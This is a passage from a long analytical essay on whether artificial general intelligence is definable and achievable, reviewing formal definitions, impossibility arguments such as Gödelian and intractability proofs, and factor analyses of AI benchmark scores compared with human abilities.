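Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most ambitious formal definition of general intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal version is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses an action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all computable environments, from a coin-guessing game to a simulated city, each of which gives rewards that add up to at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about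 one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E.

Legg and Hutter's formula is coherent and avoids the no-free-lunch result, since it doesn't give all environments equal weight. It also yields a single number for a mind with many abilities. Kelly doubts that anyone can justify one set of weights over another, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Legg and Hutter choose to give simpler environments more weight. That gives human tasks no special treatment, so an agent could score well on vast numbers of short abstract games and still be useless in a hospital. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure how simple each environment is.

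Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning their definition into a test would raise practical problems. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, since no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. They seem to treat the maximum score as a requirement, but the formula gives every agent a score even if none can reach the maximum.

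Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, what counts as success, and how much time, computing power and data the system may use. If general means "able to solve any problem", no system can qualify, because some problems can't be solved by any program. If "any" is restricted to certain problems, the meaning depends entirely on the restriction. This is a problem of definition, and researchers can fix it by specifying the missing details.

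Majumdar also proves that tiny changes in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. If the standard is success on 95% of tasks and a system achieves exactly 95%, replacing one easy task in a thousand with one that it fails would disqualify it, even though its abilities haven't changed. Any test with a pass mark has this defect.

He also shows that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, even if the system tries to certify itself. He infers that self-improvement schemes that rely on such certification are ill-posed. The obstacle comes from Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about the behaviour of other programs. The theorem also rules out a general procedure for checking whether any given program sorts lists correctly, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. A developer can also improve a system by testing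 it on samples, without a certificate that covers every possible case.

### Do specialists always win?

Without the theorem, whether specialists beat generalists is an empirical question, and Goldfeder and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that they do. Organisms that can live in many habitats are rarely the best adapted to any of them. A network that learns several tasks at once can do worse on each if the tasks need conflicting settings, a problem called negative transfer. And DeepMind made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins by building a program, AlphaFold, for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't want one AI to fold both proteins and laundry. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in the journal *Daedalus*, likewise observe that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though they mention a hope for more generic ones.

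Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, add an argument about energy use. They want to replace one giant model with a "society" of small expert models, each trained on carefully chosen data and explicit maps of the concepts in its field. For a question about a new drug, a lightweight general model would send parts to a legal model and a biochemical one. Only the models needed for each question would run, so each answer would use much less energy. They think large language models reason deeply only in fields that already have rigorous abstractions, such as mathematics and programming.

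Mathematics is a good test of the claim. In 2024 DeepMind gave the International Mathematical Olympiad problems to two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took the systems days. In 2025 a version of DeepMind's general-purpose model, Gemini, scored 35, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary English and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI got the same score.

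The comparison isn't controlled, because the problems were different and the general models had an extra year of progress. DeepMind had also given its Gemini version additional training on mathematical reasoning and provided it with a collection of good solutions. Still, within a year, general models passed the best specialised systems of 2024, and they have also succeeded outside contests, as in Astra's work on prime numbers.

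General and specialised models have been used together in protein design. Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, built a team of agents on GPT-4o, a general language model. With occasional human guidance, the agents devised a procedure for designing nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins. The procedure used AlphaFold-Multimer to predict structures, a language model for proteins, and a program that estimates binding energy. It produced 92 designs, two of which showed improved binding to recent variants of the virus in laboratory tests. GPT-4o chose the approach and wrote much of the code, but it probably could not have predicted the structures by itself.

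These cases count against the claim that specialists *must* win, but not against the claim that specialised tools are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception, saying a general system won't match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different inputs to different parts of its network, as many large models do. But if a general model that wins is counted as a set of specialists, no result could count against the theory, and it no longer predicts anything about what a single product will be able to do. The same is true of Belova and colleagues' society. They expect it to approach the breadth of AGI, so a person who typed in a question would be dealing with a general system, as with Drexler's collection of services.

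### Gödel's theorem

The oldest mathematical argument that machines can't match human minds is in the philosopher J. R. Lucas's *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). It relies on a limit that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 for formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply mechanically. If such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence, called G, that it can't prove. Roughly, G states that the system does not prove G, so if the system proved G, it would prove something false.

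Lucas started by supposing that a machine could prove exactly the mathematical truths that he could. Because the machine follows rules, it amounts to a formal system, and that system has a sentence G that it can't prove. Lucas argued that he could see that G is true, so he could do something that the machine couldn't, which contradicts the assumption. He thought the same argument worked for any machine, and concluded that no machine is equivalent to his mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994, and suggested that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate.

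The argument depends on Lucas being able to see that G is true. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out early on, he can do so only if he knows that the system is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including G. Lucas can prove only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. A mathematician may have good reason to believe that a simple system is consistent, but nobody has such a reason for a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician can prove. People's beliefs about mathematics have turned out to be inconsistent before.

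Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that the Gödelian argument shows at most a limit on self-knowledge: if I am a machine, I can't know which machine I am and also know that it is consistent. Another reply applies the same kind of reasoning to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't, and we don't conclude that he is less intelligent. Even Bui (2025), who thinks that neural networks can't become AGI at any scale, argues against the Gödelian argument in an appendix to *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*.

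The argument also applies poorly to present AI. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a language model guesses, makes mistakes and revises its answers, much as people do. The theorem doesn't prevent it from guessing that G is true. Even if Lucas were right that people have some mathematical insight no computer could fully reproduce, computers could still surpass people in medicine, law, engineering and nearly all of mathematics, where sentences like G seldom come up.

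### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer objections to it. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models and that nobody can produce an adequate model of a human being, so no computer can reproduce human intelligence. They are materialists, and their argument doesn't appeal to a soul or claim that computers are too slow.

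They call human beings complex systems in a technical sense, meaning systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond to context and have no stable set of possible states. The formal core of the argument is that the behaviour of such systems is non-ergodic, which means that following one case for a long time does not give the same average as looking at many cases at once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a gambler who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds a typical gambler has about 50 cents, but the expected wealth is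 about $13,000 because a few gamblers win enormous amounts.

Machine learning depends on the future resembling the past. A developer measures a model's errors on sample data and uses them to estimate its errors in use. This is sound if both sets of data come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases with the same probabilities. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life keeps generating new distributions, so good results in training and testing don't guarantee that a model will perform well later. They say that people can respond adequately to such new situations without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is.

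Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections that are popular with their opponents. The first cites the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can imitate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorems apply only to a fixed function, and that they show suitable settings exist, not that training will find them. The second objection relies on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Opponents argue that the brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure.

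That is a good argument against trying to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but AI developers don't plan to do that. The argument depends on the assumption that producing intelligence requires an adequate model of a system that already has it. But evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and engineers trained language models without a theory of grammar. Landgrebe and Smith also say that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. The person whose brain it is doesn't predict one either, and a machine that coped with the world as well as that person would be an AGI on most definitions.

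The lack of a statistical guarantee doesn't make learning impossible. A learner loses its guarantee when conditions change, but it may still do well if something useful stays the same, as physical laws and the meanings of most words do. Mathematics can also describe some non-ergodic processes, and a few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, the case for impossibility must rest on the other features of those systems, because the formal definition of ergodicity doesn't establish it. Guerzhoy makes the related point, in another context, that whether a machine can learn from experience is a contingent fact about our universe, so anyone who denies that it can needs evidence about our universe.

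Landgrebe and Smith cite results from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, as evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found that 59.4% were materially flawed, and several companies' models could recite some reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems and uses some private code, leading models first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. These findings are good reasons to distrust scores, but Landgrebe and Smith say the findings don't prove machines incapable, and they describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

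Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with unfamiliar material will show machines failing to cope with sequences absent from their training. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against this prediction. They could fairly reply that a game with fixed rules is a simple system in their sense, but they would then need to name a test that people pass, that they expect machines to keep failing, and that doesn't simply check whether the test-taker is human.

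If they are right, no machine will respond to all of life as flexibly as a person does. But they accept that partial models work, and a large collection of such models could still do much of the world's paid work.

### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with humanlike abilities exists in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

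Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks humanlike responses to situations. She only needs a small but real chance of success, and the program only has to do slightly better than picking responses at random. They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia Theorem is that it is intractable, meaning that the time or data needed to solve it grows disproportionately as situations become more complex.

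The proof works by contradiction and uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of examples, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer, with a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which, and it is hard. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved the underlying result that learning programs is NP-hard. An efficient method for learning programs would therefore give efficient methods for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

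Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the program it produced on fresh examples, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if none did, there is no such predictor. She would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible, so her method can't exist.

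Van Rooij and colleagues reject as false the claim that AGI is inevitable within the foreseeable future. They describe existing systems as "decoys" that look humanlike only because people haven't tested them hard enough. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because anyone who could make the pieces and join them efficiently would have solved the intractable problem.

Guerzhoy found the flaw in the step where Dr. Ingenia reuses her method. The method only had to work on data about human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic scrambling function that looks nothing like human behaviour. Her method could therefore succeed on human data and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from *any* such source, but then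 it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

To show this, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues' very low standard, doing better than chance, also suggests that the proof rules out too much. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so any chatbot that usually gives a relevant answer beats chance by a wide margin, even after a long conversation.

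A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to predict, but this may not show that their behaviour is hard to learn, because they usually need pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. The proof would also have to cover every inductive bias that might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI through learning infeasible, not that it is feasible.

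Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to machines that behave *like people*. A program that learns chess by playing against itself, or mathematics by having a computer check its proofs, is trained to win or to be correct, whether or not a person would do it the same way. The theorem would then support the divergence argument's claim that machines will be unlike us, but it wouldn't rule out machines that are better than we are.

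## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together or separately?

Whether a machine could surpass people at all 49 of Kelly's elements of thought depends largely on how strongly its abilities are correlated. People's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained it by a single "general intelligence", or *g*. Researchers now apply psychologists' methods to AI, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

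### How to count dimensions

The researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which is 1 if the scores rise in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Next, the researchers find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first principal component. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it captures. If the researchers first put all the benchmarks on the same scale, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

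If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first principal component explains (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variance in scores. With 12 benchmarks, that is 8% if *r* is 0, 75% if *r* is 0.73, and 100% if *r* is 1. People's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, which would give roughly half.

Factor analysis is a similar method that describes only what the benchmarks share, leaving out whatever is peculiar to a single benchmark. Its main result, the general factor, usually resembles the first component, but percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

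### The general factor in AI

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Part of the difference may arise because machines don't get tired or distracted, which makes their scores more reliable, and because none of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which broad tests of human intelligence include. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the scores reflected intelligence or only what the models had already learned.

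The research group Epoch AI found much the same on 17 newer and harder benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

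This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to put models on one scale. No single benchmark works for long, because models eventually get nearly everything right. But when some models have taken both an old and a new benchmark, their scores show how much harder the new one is. The index links 41 benchmarks in this way, and models get a higher score for doing better on harder ones. Its median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, partly because it is calculated from them. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so the index predicts scores on some benchmarks poorly.

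Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single scale of ability leaves out. In data from late 2025, the first component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores, and it gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

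Two more analyses find one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. The paper presents this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and finds that two dimensions predict missing scores best. The first is general capability, and the second separates benchmarks by subject.

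### One cause or many?

A general factor summarizes correlations, but it doesn't show that one ability causes them. Psychologists have argued about this since Spearman. He thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, but in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can also arise if tests draw on large, overlapping samples of small, separate abilities.

Epoch AI describes two ways the abilities of AI models could be related. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves the whole model. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, which improve together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

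AI abilities have sometimes risen separately and sometimes together. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries are stronger evidence, although such training might also improve other abilities.

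Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This weakens the case for a single mental ability inside the models, but size could still be a common cause that makes their abilities rise together, if making a network larger improves nearly everything it does.

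In a deep world, the remaining gaps between machines and people should mostly close as models improve. In a contingent world, a gap can last until somebody finds it worth paying to close. This matters for the divergence argument because people's advantages are more likely to last in a contingent world, at tasks where the market is small or the training data are hard to collect, though neither world has a fixed set of tasks at which people must stay ahead.

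### Krakauer's rise and fall

Release dates complicate all of these results. Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so any table that includes both will show strong correlations between abilities, even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. Epoch AI warns that this affects its figures, since some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025.

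Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tries to separate the two effects. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the table is filled, because the early models have no scores on the new tests and later models often have none on the old ones. Nineteen models have scores on all five tests in a core battery, which covers general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The correlations between these tests are all positive, and the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

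To describe how many dimensions the scores really have, he uses a formula for effective dimension:

*d* = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

If five tests were unrelated, each eigenvalue would be 1 and *d* would be 5²/5 = 5. If a single dimension explained everything, the eigenvalues would be 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and *d* would be 25/25 = 1. Krakauer lists eigenvalues of 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. They add up to 5.03, and their squares add up to 20.39, so *d* = 25.30/20.39, or about 1.24. By this measure, five tests of apparently different skills give little more than one dimension of information.

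He then divides the models into four periods and repeats the analysis on four tests, without the graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that general ability is splitting, with models that search deeply for answers diverging from those that recall a great deal.

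But the final figure, 64%, comes from only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the eight models in the second period to remove any real correlation, the first component still captured more than 61% of the variance one time in twenty. Chance has an even larger effect with four models, so 64% is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. Krakauer says he can't test the last period, and he calls its second dimension suggestive.

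Saturation could also lower the correlations between test scores. By late 2024 the leading models were getting most of the questions right on the older tests. When every score is near the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, and noise on one test doesn't correlate with noise on another.

Another comparison gives better support for a decline. On all five tests, the first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Models in the third period appeared within about six months of each other, so release dates can't explain much. Krakauer also removed the trend over time from the scores of all 19 models by keeping only how far each score was above or below what its release date predicted. This lowered the first component from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. In all his tests, the second component was no larger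 than chance would produce. The general factor therefore seems to have weakened a little but remained dominant, though seven models per period are very few.

Krakauer's other argument, that models gain one skill at the expense of another, is less convincing. After he subtracts the general component, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The component gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to be about −1/4, and he found −0.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. Which tests pair up may still be informative, and competition mathematics does stay close to graduate-level science.

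He concludes that AI isn't heading towards AGI but towards a more varied "society of minds". His conclusion depends on his unusual view that progress towards AGI would appear as a single component taking over. On most definitions, AGI is a level of ability, so a group of models could become more varied while each got closer to it.

### Larger samples

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses more data and more recent models. It covers 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 of its chosen benchmarks on a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so some of the 96 are closely related. The first principal component captures 79.4% of the variance in scores. A general dimension was therefore still dominant nearly two years after reasoning models arrived, which counts against the idea that it was collapsing.

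Release date explains about half the variation in Zhu's general factor. When he removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. They don't form a separate factor, so models that do well on academic tests also tend to do well on these. When Zhu predicted a model's score on one of them from its other scores, three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a single average. Three factors did better with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with some others.

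The abilities of the best models seem to vary more independently. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) finds one dominant factor when weak and strong models are analyzed together, but an effective dimension of between 2.86 and 4.80 in the top half of each leaderboard. The effective dimension is 7.12 for 49 leading models on 31 benchmarks, which include writing, agentic and visual tasks. Some of the extra dimensions may be noise, which has a larger effect when models have similar scores. But a wider range of tests can also reveal more real differences, so studies with four or five academic tests probably exaggerate how much AI abilities rise together.

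Removing the effect of time is the right way to test whether models of the same age have different strengths. It is less suitable for testing whether AI will overtake people at everything, because AI would do so through steady improvement across all abilities, and the adjustment removes that trend. The raw correlations reflect the improvement, whatever its cause.

They also change the calculation for Kelly's 49 elements. Suppose a machine again has a 90% chance of surpassing people on each one, but every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.73 and the abilities follow bell curves. The chance of surpassing people on all 49 is then about 55%, compared with 0.6% if the abilities were independent. Nobody has measured the correlations between Kelly's elements, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a long list of abilities is not much of an obstacle if the abilities tend to rise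 together.

### People on the same scales

AI models can have a strong general factor and still have a jagged profile compared with people, because the correlation between the models' scores on different tests doesn't show how people score. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 on visual puzzles. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the differences between the models. But if people score 40 in mathematics and 95 on the puzzles, all three models are ahead of people in mathematics and far behind them on the puzzles.

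Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have struggled with the puzzles but done better than guessing on the science questions, so no single scale of ability can rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one dimension of skill to four and added nine groups of people as test-takers, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. The extended index weights the four skills separately for each benchmark, then compares a test-taker's weighted total with the benchmark's difficulty to calculate the expected score. The researchers named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

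| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
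| Older question answering | Reading and common-sense questions | Unknown, since nobody has tested the leading models |

The lead in science is less impressive than it sounds, because it seems to come mostly from breadth of recall. The benchmarks cover whole fields, whereas a human expert knows one part of a field well. On a test of hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. By this analysis, every model since 2023 has been ahead of all the human groups in science, but few people think the chatbots of 2023 were better scientists than a committee of experts.

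If recent trends continue, models will pass individual experts on the puzzles by spring 2027 and committees of experts on agentic work by the middle of that year. These dates could easily change, because only 6% of the table is filled and the average test-taker has about six scores. The researchers also had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Repeated runs of the analysis without these assumptions found different sets of skills. Ten runs with the assumptions found the same skills, but four of them placed the human groups at different levels. In those four, models were close to passing every group at agentic work but hadn't yet reached the average person on the puzzles. The comparison is good evidence that the human lead varies greatly by skill, but much weaker evidence about when any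 particular lead will end.

### Averaging an uneven profile

GPT-5's total of 57 on the ten-ability test from Hendrycks and colleagues hid a very uneven profile. Its marks out of ten were:

- 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing
- 9 for general knowledge
- 7 for on-the-spot reasoning
- 6 for hearing
- 4 for vision, for working memory and for retrieving long-term memories
- 3 for speed
- 0 for storing new long-term memories

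Seven of the ten abilities had improved since GPT-4, two years earlier. Scores rose from 0 to 7 for on-the-spot reasoning and from 0 to 6 for hearing, but didn't change for speed or either kind of long-term memory. Scores rise together less on a set of tests based on human psychology, which deliberately includes things that people find easy, than on the industry's usual benchmarks.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the scores for every area. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines the scores differently, because an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because the weakest part of a system often limits the whole.

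His measure uses a family of averages with an exponent *p*:

*M*(*p*) = (the average of each score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, in which the scores are multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores dominate. Three imaginary systems, each with three abilities, show the effect.

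| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 90, 90, 10 | 63 | 43 | 25 |
| System B | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System C | 100, 100, 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |

System C is the most general by the arithmetic mean and the least general by the other two measures. System B goes from last to first, although no system's abilities have changed.

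Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-5's score from 58 (his figure for the total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. He argues that the lower numbers are more realistic because they are close to the models' scores on hard reasoning tests, such as GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But there is no particular reason to expect scores on a puzzle test to match an index of ten abilities, and ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen greatly.

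Multiplying scores also penalizes a person heavily for lacking one ability. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. A blind professor with full marks in nine abilities and zero for vision then gets a geometric mean of 25 out of 100. Using one ten-thousandth instead would give 40. A measure of general intelligence shouldn't rate a blind professor so low, or depend so heavily on an arbitrary tiny number.

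Fourati is right that an average can hide a crippling weakness, but how much the weakness matters depends on the job. A lack of long-term memory hardly matters for translating a letter but matters a great deal for managing a team. Both scoring methods also cap each ability at 100, so a machine far better at mathematics than any mathematician gets the same mark as a well-educated adult. The scores can therefore show how close a machine comes to matching a well-educated adult's abilities, but not whether it is superintelligent.

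### Where models are still weak

Abstract puzzles were until recently the standard example of something people find easy and machines don't. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored over 85% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2 in this year's competition. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The teams built their systems for the contest, so the results show that machines can solve such puzzles, but not that one general system can solve them and do everything else too.

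General models have improved just as quickly on ARC-AGI-3, the version with interactive games. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's near-perfect score to OpenAI's harness, the software that passes information to the model and stores its notes. The title is a little unfair, because the harness doesn't solve the games. But Astra scored much lower when it couldn't keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that its remaining difficulty was with memory rather than working out the rules.

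Memory is also the clearest gap in the ten-ability test. Hendrycks and colleagues call developers' workarounds for it "capability contortions". Instead of remembering, a model can reread a long record of what has happened so far or search a collection of documents. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and would fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They were judging the systems of 2025, and better harnesses have since made the workarounds more effective. But a model that looks up its notes still doesn't get better at the job the way a new employee does.

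Models that score highly on general benchmarks don't yet work reliably in a particular organisation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This may be because the models lacked the months that employees have had to learn what their colleagues want, although ordinary mistakes could also explain it. One small research organisation isn't typical of the economy, but the trial is closer to a real job than an exam is.

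Nearly all of this evidence leaves out physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded movement and touch because they wanted to measure only mental abilities, and every test used by Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer and Zhu takes place on a computer. A general factor in these tests therefore covers only work done on a computer, and doesn't show whether a model that improves at law and programming will also get better at controlling a robot's hands.

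## Do AI systems become more or less like people as they improve?

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She suggests testing it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof in the early 1900s. Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he watched his questioner and stopped tapping when the person's posture relaxed.

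A machine can resemble people in its answers, its mistakes or its internal processing, and it can become more like them in one way while becoming less like them in another. Answers are the least informative of the three, because if every question on a test has one right answer, any system that improves will give more of the answers a competent person gives, however it arrives at them. The argument that AI will diverge from human intelligence is mainly that its mistakes and processing will stay unlike ours or become even more different.

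### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Two classifiers, which may be people or machines, sort the same images into categories. They agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two accurate classifiers will often agree by chance, so the formula corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

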